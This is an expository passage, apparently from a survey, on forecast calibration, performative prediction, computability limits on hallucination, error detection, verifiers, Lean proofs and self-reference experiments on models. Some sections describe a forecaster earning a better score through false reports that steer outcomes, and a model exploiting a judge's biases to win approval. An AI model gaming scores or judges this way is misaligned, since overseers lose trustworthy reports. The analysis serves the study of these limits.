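Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic rule can keep this smoothed error below any chosen tolerance in the long run, against every opponent. Since anyone can calculate a deterministic rule's next forecast, the guarantee holds even when the opponent knows the forecasts in advance. The guarantee depends on the weights changing continuously with the report, much as a logical inductor depends on traders whose orders change continuously with the price.

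The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In one of their examples, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Together, that makes 90 rainy days out of 300, or exactly 30%, but someone planning a picnic would have done much better knowing which of the two forecasts had been given.

### Reports that make themselves accurate

A forecast can affect its own outcome even when nobody opposes the forecaster. This is called *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that names the fastest route, which then becomes congested because many drivers take it. A model's confidence that Jefferson was the third president cannot change whether he was, but its estimate of the chance that a bank will fail could change that chance if enough customers read it.

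*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines f(p) as the probability of an event after the forecaster reports p. A report that makes itself accurate is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists, because f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so the graph of f must meet the line y = p. Brouwer's theorem extends this to events with more than two outcomes. There is exactly one fixed point if any change in the report changes the real probability by at most a fixed fraction (below 1) of that change, such as half. The event that happens only when the report is below 0.5 has no fixed point, because f jumps from 1 to 0 there without ever equaling p.

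Some cases have several fixed points. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react so that

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer 10%, though the bank's customers would.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) recounts an earlier debate about this problem. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public economic forecasts are generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied with fixed-point theorems, which show that an accurate forecast exists but not how to find it. Perdomo gives an efficient method that works even when f has jumps. It produces a randomised forecaster that passes any chosen finite set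 of calibration tests to within a small error, as long as each test changes continuously with the report.

A forecaster can also make the forecast conditional on people's reactions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If the stated chance of many cases is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. No single probability is right, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision.

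### Why a proper score need not reward accuracy

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. For a reported probability p and a true probability q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The Brier score is proper when q is fixed. If q depends on the report, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the event easier to predict.

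Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 60%, where the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster reports 100%, the real probability rises to 80%, and the loss is

(1 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20.

The false report scores better because the expected loss for this f simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls as the reported probability p rises.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this happens with every strictly proper scoring rule (one that only the true probability optimises), not just the Brier score. For any such rule and any report other than complete certainty, there is an f whose only fixed point is that report but under which a different report scores better. If f is drawn at random from a wide class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes,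 the best-scoring report was on average a distance of 0.10 from the real probabilities.

For events with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some scoring rules can keep this error as small as desired. But these rules make the stakes very uneven. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

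Conditional forecasts don't solve the incentive problem either. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and a decision-maker chooses the action with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster can reduce this to about 0.19 by falsely claiming that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time and honestly reporting 25% for the worse one. The decision-maker then chooses the worse action, so the false forecast is never tested.

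Several remedies change how the score is used. One is to improve the forecast as if the outcome were fixed, observe the new outcome, and repeat. In the example with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a forecaster who starts at 100% observes a frequency of 80%, reports 80%, then observes 70%, and continues towards 60%. Training a language model to predict existing text also treats the outcome as fixed, since a prediction cannot change what someone has already written. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only an estimate of (p − q)², which removes the reward for making events predictable but requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, so they cannot all gain by steering the decision towards an easier question.

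### Calibrated forecasts that carry no information

The better calibrated of two forecasts can even be the less useful one. In an example by Perdomo, the real probability is one percentage point above any report up to 50%, and one point below any higher report. A forecaster who chooses at random, with equal chance, between reporting 50% and reporting very slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated under any continuous test. The event then happens about half the time, and the Brier loss is about 0.25, close to the worst that any report could get. A report of 0% is one point too low, but the event then happens only 1% of the time, and the loss is 0.01.

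The same weakness appears when forecasts have no influence at all. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group of identical reports, so it is 0 if each group contains only true statements or only false ones. Consider three forecasters who judge a set of statements, 70% of which are true:

| Reports | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
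|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every statement | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% for one half and 50% for the other, both correct as frequencies | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 80% for every true statement and 20% for every false one | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The first forecaster always states the base rate, the overall share of true statements. Its reports are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone tell a true statement from a false one. The third forecaster is the only one with a calibration error, but it separates true statements from false ones perfectly.

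*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every proper scoring rule splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and that a calibrated forecaster remains calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. Refinement is less robust, because which of two calibrated forecasters counts as better informed can depend on the rule.

A stricter pass/fail test doesn't solve the problem. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass such a test, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can be just as likely to pass, whatever the outcomes, by randomising their forecasts in the right way.

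Foster and Hart (2023) therefore argue in *Calibeating* that a test of expertise should use the Brier score. They also give a simple way to repair poor calibration without losing information, which is to keep a forecaster's groups but replace each stated number with the frequency observed so far in its group. The third forecaster's 80% and 20% would soon become 100% and 0%. The first forecaster would gain nothing, because that forecaster puts all the statements, true and false, in a single group.

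## Computability results and whether they apply to real models

An event that happens exactly when a forecast is below 50% makes every forecast miss. A single question does the same to a model that must answer yes or no:

Will your answer to this question be "No"?

If the model answers "Yes", its answer is not "No", so "Yes" is wrong. If it answers "No", the correct answer was "Yes". Choosing at random doesn't help, because the question is about the answer the model actually gives. An onlooker can answer correctly, as can the model on a second pass, and the model can avoid the error by abstaining. The same is true of the sentence about a first verdict of "incorrect".

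In 1936 Alan Turing showed that ordinary questions about computer programs can have the same effect as a question that mentions its own answer. Suppose a model M always answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a given program will eventually stop. Anyone with a copy of M can write a program P that runs M on the question "Does P ever stop?", then runs forever if M answers "Yes" and stops if M answers "No". Either way, M is wrong about P. (P can work out its own text, which it needs for the question, by the method behind the diagonal lemma.) Another model may be right about P, but it will be wrong about a program built from it in the same way.

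No program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) explains why every model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If a model were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would give a program that solves the problem. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) argues that random sampling doesn't avoid this limit, because if a model gave the right answer with a probability above one half for every program, always taking its likelier answer would solve the halting problem.

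### The inevitability theorem

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, extended this kind of argument from programs to any subject. They treat a model as a program that gives an output for every input, and the truth as a function f that gives the one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates, in their sense, if at every stage of its training it differs from f somewhere. To construct an f that defeats a whole list of models, they go down the diagonal of a table:

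| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| f | Yes | Yes | No |

The function f, which gives the correct answers, differs from model 1's answer on question 1, from model 2's answer on question 2, and so on. The list of models can be infinite, as long as a program can generate it, and it can include every stage of every model's training. A variant makes every model on the list wrong infinitely often. The list can also contain just one model, so every computable model is wrong under some f. Xu and colleagues infer that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating.

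The proof by Xu and colleagues builds its ground-truth function f from the models' answers, and nothing ensures that f agrees with the facts. The proof shows that each model gets some possible truth wrong, which is a much weaker claim than that it gets the actual truth wrong. Since f is computable, some other program gets all of it right. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one. That is a good answer for the halting problem, where the facts are fixed in advance and no program can supply them all, but not for history or geography.

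The inference about self-prevention also has little to do with self-reference, because the theorem covers every program, including one that checks the model from outside. Xu and colleagues also count a group of models as one model. By contrast, the correct answer to the forced-answer question changes with the model's reply, so no program can answer it correctly about itself, regardless of training.

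### Infinitely many errors can be very rare

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never give users a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If the model answers the first twenty questions correctly and every later one incorrectly, fewer than one in a million of the answers users get will be wrong on average.

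In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that training can make errors negligibly rare, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises its training examples and returns an empty string for anything else. If the examples are all correct and come from the same source as later questions, then with enough examples, a new question is very likely to be one the program has memorised.

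The number of examples that counts as enough can be impractically large. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the program may need to see most of those that people might ask. Suzuki and colleagues show that no other method does much better in the worst case without assumptions about how language works. They don't recommend the program, but use it to argue, correctly, that the diagonal argument can't explain why actual models make errors. But the guarantee is an average over questions from a fixed source, so it doesn't hold when someone searches for questions that the model gets wrong. It also assumes that the correct answers are fixed before the model replies, so it doesn't cover the forced-answer question.

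### What abstention costs

A model that abstains on every question is never wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, therefore asks how much a model can answer without ever being wrong. The model always replies "Yes", "No" or "I don't know".

Take sentences of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves some of them and refutes others, meaning that it proves their negations. It seems reasonable to require "Yes" for every sentence that PA proves and "No" for every sentence that it refutes, and to let the model abstain on the rest. Yet no program can do this. If one could, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence D for which PA proves:

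D if and only if the program does not answer "Yes" to D.

1. Suppose the program answers "Yes" to D. PA can prove that it does, by following the program's calculation, so PA refutes D. The program should have answered "No".
2. Suppose it answers "No" or "I don't know". PA can prove this too, so PA proves D. The program should have answered "Yes".

Logicians call the two sets of sentences *computably inseparable*. The result is old, and Imamura claims only to put it to a new use. A program that always replies and never errs must abstain even on some sentences that PA settles. There must be infinitely many of these, since a table could supply any finite number of missing answers.

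A program that is allowed to run forever can do better by searching through all PA proofs until it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. It will answer every sentence that PA settles, but it will never reply to the others, and the user can't tell whether to keep waiting. Imamura shows that for more complicated pairs of sets, the trade-off holds even if the program is allowed to run forever.

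Some subjects do not have this problem. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, so a program can answer every question in it correctly without abstaining. But on the hardest questions, the number of steps any such program needs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the question. Xu and colleagues therefore list Presburger arithmetic among the subjects where every fast model must make errors.

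### Learning to detect errors

A detector that watches a model from outside also faces a formal limit, which depends on what the detector learns from. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector doesn't know which world is actual. It sees true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can look up which statements are true in each world and check whether the model would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if its guesses are eventually right and stay right.

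Suppose that statements are numbered, that only statement 1 is true in world 1, only statements 1 and 2 are true in world 2, and so on, and that every statement is true in one further world. The model produces every statement, so it makes errors in every world but the last. The detector first receives statement 1 over and over. This might be world 1, so the detector must eventually report errors. When it does, it starts receiving statements 1 and 2 until it reports errors again, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so this is the world in which the model makes no errors, yet the detector reports errors infinitely often.

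The detector fails because true statements never show that anything else is false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when the detector could work out from true statements which world it is in. Earlier results by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin show that this is impossible for most collections of worlds. It is possible for some, such as the collection in which the true statements of world n are the multiples of n. The number n itself eventually appears, and from then on the smallest number seen so far identifies the world. (Karbasi and colleagues cite this collection as one that has no detector, but the smallest-number rule provides one.)

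Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector is also given false statements labelled as false. It reports errors once it receives a false statement that the model would produce. Karbasi and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is limited, because their labels eventually cover every statement, while human labels cover a tiny sample. The detector also has no way to determine whether its current result of "no errors" is final, and that result applies to everything the model might produce, whereas a user usually wants to know about one answer.

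### Applying Gödel, Tarski and Löb to language models

Other papers apply the theorems about formal systems directly. In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) represents the reasoning part of a model as a formal theory. The theory must be consistent, contain enough arithmetic, and have axioms that a program can list. Barkley Rosser strengthened Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in 1936 by proving that any such theory has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. Majumdar concludes that the model cannot solve that sentence.

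This last step is a mistake. Under Majumdar's own definitions, the sentences that the theory settles are only some of the tasks that the model can solve, so the model can still be able to answer a sentence that the theory doesn't settle. It might use a stronger theory, look up the answer, or guess. The conclusion does hold for a system that accepts only what one fixed theory proves, as some automated provers do.

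Majumdar also uses Löb's theorem to argue that such a system cannot perform "unrestricted self-verification". By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove that everything it proves is true. But a model can mark its answer about a president "correct" without attempting such a proof.

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) describes a similar argument by Banerjee and colleagues, who use Gödel's theorem to conclude that a model can't verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. This argument confuses two meanings of "incomplete". Training data are incomplete when they lack facts, which developers can add. A consistent theory of arithmetic stays incomplete whatever axioms anyone adds, provided that it stays consistent and a program can still list the axioms. Banerjee and colleagues also connect error detection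 to the halting problem. That argument is sounder, but it only rules out a detector that is right about every program, and checking answers to factual questions, such as questions about presidents, doesn't require one.

### How real models differ from the ones in the theorems

A language model on its own accepts a limited number of tokens, so it has only finitely many possible inputs. A large enough table could hold the right answer to each, as long as the answers don't depend on the table. Theorems about infinitely many inputs therefore don't apply to the model alone, although they apply in principle if it can run programs and store unlimited notes. No model's input limit excludes the forced-answer question, which is only eight words long.

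Finite size imposes its own limit. At most 2ⁿ different models can be stored in n bits, which is too few to cover every possible set of answers to n + 1 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A bigger model raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

Real models also contradict themselves. Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem restrict only consistent theories that contain everything that follows from their axioms. They imply nothing about a model that accepts a statement, rejects the same statement in other words, and misses an obvious consequence of both. Such a model still makes errors, since one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. Turing's argument requires only a program that gives an answer, whether or not its answers are consistent.

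Most practical questions are bounded. No method can always tell whether a program will ever stop, but running it for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit. The difficulty with bounded questions is the amount of computation they need. A program that runs a model and then does the opposite of what the model predicts takes slightly longer than the model, so a model limited to a million steps can't be right about every program that runs for slightly more than a million. Simple tasks can also need a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters, and at length 30 there are more than a billion of these.

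The effect of access to outside data is harder to assess. Xu and colleagues exempt models that use search engines or databases from their theorem, and Shi and colleagues call retrieval an "absolute" escape. But Shi and colleagues model retrieval as an oracle that is right by definition. Their proof uses a question about one model's output, which a second system with access to the oracle answers correctly. The second system succeeds only because the question is not about its own output; it would fail on a question that was. A real search engine is a program with a finite collection of documents, so a model that uses one is still a computable program.

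Retrieval still helps greatly with ordinary facts if the documents contain them. Karpowicz distinguishes support from truth. A program can often check whether the documents support an answer, but an answer can be false despite having support or true without it.

Self-verification comes after the answer, so it avoids the trap in the forced-answer question. It doesn't make the halting problem any easier, though, because checking the answer "This program never stops" means solving the same problem again.

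### Whether a second model is a metalanguage

Developers often have a second model judge the first one's answers. This resembles Tarski's separation of object language and metalanguage, and a second model can correctly answer "Will the first model's answer be 'No'?" But in Tarski's scheme only the metalanguage can judge the object language, while two models that both use English can judge each other. Suppose someone asks model A "Will B answer 'Yes'?" and model B "Will A answer 'No'?" A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong. If A waits for B's answer, A will be right and B wrong. The loop disappears only if each model judges answers that already exist, and then a single model could do both the answering and the judging.

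A metalanguage doesn't supply any facts. Tarski's definition links the truth of "snow is white" to the colour of snow, but nobody can learn the colour from it. A second model can catch the first model's error only if it has information the first lacked or reasons differently. Mohsin and colleagues object that the same inevitability theorem applies to a correcting model. It does apply to the pair as a whole, but it doesn't prevent the second model from catching a given error made by the first.

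Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, state a stricter condition for counting a judge's approval as evidence. There must be a known limit on how often the check passes a false claim, whatever the first model does to get it passed. Good average accuracy is not enough, because model judges tend to favour their own answers, or answers of a certain length or in a certain position, and a model could exploit these biases to win approval.

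### Checks that work on untrusted programs

Some checks meet this condition. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test a program's answer for the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) without repeating the multiplication. The tester multiplies a random column of 0s and 1s by the second matrix and then by the first, and compares the result with the program's answer times the same column. If the answer is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. After 20 independent rounds, a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

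*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) defines a program checker as a procedure that examines one of a program's answers and may run the same untrusted program on other inputs to do so. The checker almost certainly accepts the answer if the program is right on all inputs, and almost certainly rejects it if the answer is wrong.

Their best-known example checks a program that compares two networks of dots and lines, without using any estimate of the program's confidence. The program must determine whether rearranging the dots can turn one network into the other. If it answers that the networks are different, the checker secretly picks one at random, shuffles its dots, and has the program test whether the result matches the first network. A correct program always gets this right if the networks really are different. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains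 no clue to which one was picked, so the program can only guess, and 20 rounds will almost certainly expose the error. If the program instead answers that the networks are the same, the checker uses further queries to find the rearrangement and then compares the lines directly.

A program can sometimes correct itself in a similar way. *Self-correction*, which *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* traces to work by Blum, Kannan and Richard Lipton, relies on a known relation between the answers for different inputs. Suppose a program should multiply numbers by 7, keeping only the last ten digits, and is wrong on 1% of inputs. The method finds the answer for x by picking a random ten-digit number r, running the program on x + r and on r, and subtracting the second result from the first. Each of the two inputs is random, so the chance that either result is wrong is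 at most 2%, even if the program is always wrong about x. A majority vote over several choices of r reduces the error further. The answers to most questions people ask language models, such as who the third and fourth US presidents were, aren't related in this way, so the method doesn't extend to them.

*Interactive proofs* generalise these checks. A verifier with little computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power and may be dishonest. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that such proofs exist for every problem in the class PSPACE, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. PSPACE does not include the halting problem. *How to Avoid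 Debate* (2026) proposes versions for AI safety in which the honest prover also needs only a reasonable amount of time, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to act as the prover. They start from the problem that a 90% score on an algebra test doesn't tell a student whether the model's answer to one particular question is right. Their models answer the question and then have to convince a verifier that people have written by hand and proved to be reliable. Amit and colleagues trained a model to do this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and a short proof is

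252 = 14 × 18  
198 = 11 × 18  
4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The first two lines show that 18 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number that divides both also divides 18, so 18 is their greatest common divisor. A reader can check the arithmetic in these three lines without trusting the model.

If a model convinces the verifier on 96% of questions, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, then the model is right on at least 95% of them. Developers can train such a model on examples of successful proofs, or reward it whenever the verifier accepts. Training doesn't guarantee that the model can prove all its correct answers, and an answer without a proof is in effect an abstention. The phrase "prove their own correctness" is a little misleading, because the assurance comes from an external verifier.

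Other researchers train the verifier as well. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. This may make solutions easier to check, but there is usually no proof that a trained verifier rejects every wrong answer.

People are poor verifiers for a different reason, since they get tired and make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues show that each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a reviewer wrongly fails a true claim on 2% of checks, and one failure is enough to reject it, the claim passes ten checks about 82% of the time.

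### Lean and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A formal proof can be checked without questioning its author. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step follows the rules. No program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is true, but a simple program can decide whether a given text is a valid proof of a sentence. A model may therefore be unable to tell whether a statement is true, but Lean can still check a proof of it.

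The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one of the big open problems in optimisation, held that any two corners of a polyhedron are connected by a path of edges whose length is bounded by a polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof produced by AI, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts described that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* and the mathematician Gil Kalai in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. The proof was verified in Lean, a computer proof checker. If the model had only written its argument in English, its own judgment that the argument was right would have been little evidence, and specialists would have had to check every step. With the Lean proof, it doesn't matter how the model found the argument or how confident it was.

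People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a formal theorem may not match the informal claim. If someone had defined "polyhedron" or "path" wrongly, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. But the definitions and the statement are usually far shorter than the proof.

The checker might also contain an error. Mathematicians have long wanted a small independent program to be able to check every computer-generated proof, a standard known as the de Bruijn criterion. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes a proof with a 27-gigabyte record, which a separate program checked in just over six hours. The researchers worried that this program might contain errors, so they set out to derive a new checker from a formal proof of the underlying theory.

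Even a simple checker can be wrong. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) examined a checker in LEDA, a widely used software library. One of the researchers used to argue that such checkers were simple enough to be assumed correct. The LEDA checker was supposed to check a matching, which is a set of links in a network, no two of which share a node, but it never checked that the links were actually in the network.

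Having a checker certify itself doesn't solve this. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) points out that an error in the checker could cause it to report that it is correct. A second, independently written checker is better evidence. Even a perfect checker only establishes that a theorem follows from Lean's axioms. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove that those axioms are consistent unless they are inconsistent. Mathematicians accept the axioms for other reasons, as they would need to for a proof written by a person.

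## Experiments with self-referential statements

Most sentences that refer to themselves aren't paradoxical. For example, "This sentence has five words" is about its own wording, not its truth, so anyone can confirm it by counting. No formal limit prevents a model from judging such sentences correctly, so any errors reflect a practical limit.

### Sentences about their own wording

Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *I am a Strange Dataset*, tested models on 200 pairs of self-referential statements. The statements in each pair begin the same way, but one ending makes the statement true and the other makes it false. For example, "The penultimate word in this sentence is" becomes true when completed with "is" and false when completed with "sentence", although "sentence" is the penultimate word of the unfinished beginning. Every false ending can similarly seem correct to a model that applies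 "this sentence" to only part of the statement.

In one test, the researchers checked which ending the model gave a higher probability. In others, they showed it a finished statement and asked whether it was true. Random guessing would score 50%. Open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters scored between about 49% and 60% on the measures based on token probabilities. GPT-4, the best model in the study, scored between 59% and 66%. People without special training scored 89% and 93% on the two measures they were tested on.

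To test whether self-reference caused the errors, the researchers rewrote 95 of the pairs so that one sentence described another, replacing "this sentence" with "the following sentence". Most models still scored close to chance. In one statement, nearly every word appears twice, but the last two appear only once. GPT-4 accepted the claim that all the words are repeated, both when the statement made it about itself and when a separate sentence made it. GPT-4 did somewhat better without self-reference on every measure, but only one difference, of 12 percentage points, was clearly larger than chance variation. Most of the difficulty therefore came from counting and locating words. The scores date from January 2024 and are mainly of historical interest.

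### Circular puzzles that have a solution

A statement about another statement's truth can be harder to judge, because its value may depend on a set of statements. In Bae's example, A is "B is true", B is "C is false", and C is "A is false and B is true". Step-by-step evaluation cannot start because each statement depends on another, but the puzzle has one solution, with A and B true and C false.

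Bae's experiment used 144 puzzles with four to six statements each. The model had to say whether one statement was true, false or underdetermined, or whether the whole puzzle was inconsistent. The main test used the 56 puzzles with exactly one solution, so "inconsistent" was always wrong. Bae calls giving that answer to a solvable puzzle a phantom paradox. The idea came from a pilot study in which models made this error in 10 of 16 answers. Bae fixed the main predictions and statistical tests before collecting any answers for the full experiment.

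Bae compared the circular puzzles with three kinds of control.

A grounded twin replaces some references with the values they have in the solution. In the small example, one could change C to "TRUE is false and TRUE is true". C is then false, which makes B true, which makes A true. The solution stays the same and the wording barely changes, but the statements now get their values in Kripke's least fixed point.

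A constraint twin expresses the same conditions without any statements about truth. For example, it replaces A's claim about B with two conditions:

bit A equals 0 or bit B equals 1  
bit A equals 1 or bit B equals 0

The solution is again the same, but the model has to search for it.

Bae added the last control because models tend to do worse on unusual text. For each circular puzzle, Bae renamed the statements in the grounded twin in different ways and picked the version to which the model assigned about the same probability as the circular puzzle. The table shows how often each model answered "inconsistent" on the circular puzzles and the two kinds of twin, followed by averages.

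| | Circular | Grounded twin | Constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| Average "inconsistent" | 45% | 14% | 9% |
| Average correct | 32% | 72% | 18% |

The average gap was 31.0 percentage points with the grounded twins, 36.4 with the constraint twins and 37.1 with the probability-matched controls. The last comparison adds little because the best match was nearly always the ordinary grounded twin. But all four models gave the circular puzzles a higher probability per token than the grounded twins, which is good evidence that unusual text did not cause the errors.

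The effect varied greatly between models. Llama-3.2-11B labeled so many grounded twins inconsistent that its gap of 11.6 points could be due to chance. Llama-3.3-70B solved 83% of the grounded twins but labeled about half the circular puzzles inconsistent, so size alone did not remove the problem. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, about a third of the answers changed, but the average gap remained.

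The word "true" did not cause the gap either. Bae replaced true and false statements with registers that are on or off in half of the circular puzzles and grounded twins, and the gap there was about the same (32.1 points, compared with 29.9 for the original wording).

A smaller test used self-referential sentences in everyday English. Some were grounded, as "This sentence is true or 2 + 2 = 4" would be. Others were ungrounded but had only one consistent value. Models called the ungrounded sentences inconsistent 23.4 points more often than the grounded ones. Most of this gap came from sentences that claim to be both true and false. Such a sentence is false, since calling it false leads to no contradiction. Qwen labelled every liar and truth-teller correctly but called all eight of these sentences inconsistent. It may have confused a sentence that states a contradiction with one that has no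 consistent value, so this test is weaker evidence about groundedness than the 23.4-point gap suggests.

### What the models' internal states revealed

Bae also looked for the answer inside the models before they wrote anything. For each layer, or processing stage, Bae averaged a model's internal states over 64 true arithmetic statements and, separately, over 64 false ones, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70". The difference between the two averages gives a truth direction, and a new state can be scored by how far it lies towards the "true" end. Bae used only layers whose direction reliably separated true from false arithmetic statements that had not been used to fit it.

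If the score contains a puzzle's answer, puzzles with the answer "true" should score higher than those with the answer "false". For grounded twins, a randomly chosen "true" puzzle outscored a randomly chosen "false" one 69% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. For circular puzzles, the figure was 44% to 51%, which is no better than chance.

It was also close to chance for constraint twins, at 52% to 60%, although models rarely called those inconsistent. So a missing answer does not by itself produce a phantom paradox. The readings also did not consistently predict individual errors. In Gemma, circular puzzles that the model called "inconsistent" scored slightly better than the others. The readings come from before the model begins its written reasoning, so they can't show whether it works out the answer later.

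Several of Bae's other predictions failed:

- Bae expected larger changes in the late layers for circular puzzles than for grounded twins, but found no overall difference.
- Attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, was supposed to be more widely spread for circular puzzles. It was very slightly less so.
- Constraint twins were supposed to resemble grounded twins internally, but their truth scores resembled those of circular puzzles.

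A classifier that used a broader set of internal measurements told circular puzzles from their grounded counterparts almost perfectly within a single model. Bae then trained it on three models at a time and tested it on the fourth. It picked out the circular puzzle in 96% of pairs for Llama-3.3-70B and 88% for Qwen, but in only 38% for Llama-3.2-11B and 13% for Gemma. Guessing would get 50%. The 13% score means the pattern learned from the other models was reversed in Gemma. A monitoring tool based on such measurements would therefore need separate calibration for each model.

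### What the results imply for frontier systems

Bae tested only four models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how frontier systems behave. Bae also used a single prompt format, asked for only a brief explanation and capped each answer at 4,096 tokens. A system that reasons for longer or runs code could check all 64 possible combinations of truth values in a six-statement puzzle, though it might never start if it mistakes the puzzle for a paradox. Qwen, which reasoned at length, was the most accurate of the four and rarely reported a phantom paradox, but one such model is not enough to establish that longer reasoning was the cause.

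### Tests that reward the answer "paradox"

The error is easy to miss because many tests don't include circular statements with a solution. ParaSuite (2026), a project that aims to improve models' reasoning through paradoxes, includes a benchmark where models identify and explain the contradictions in paradoxes. Bae warns that tests of paradoxes also need solvable circular puzzles, or they reward a model for answering "paradox" whenever a statement refers to truth. Knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver works out which speakers are telling the truth, have a different weakness. They are all circular, so they can't show whether a model fails because of the circularity or because the puzzle is hard.

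Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had a strong tendency to answer "paradox". Lee took 17 philosophical cases, including the liar sentence and a shape that is both a square and a circle. For each case, Lee wrote three variations and one coherent statement on the same topic. The model chose one of four labels for each of the 85 statements.

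| Expected label | Statements | Labelled "paradox" |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox | 32 | 31 |
| Contradiction | 24 | 12 |
| Underdetermined | 12 | 7 |
| Coherent | 17 | 8 |

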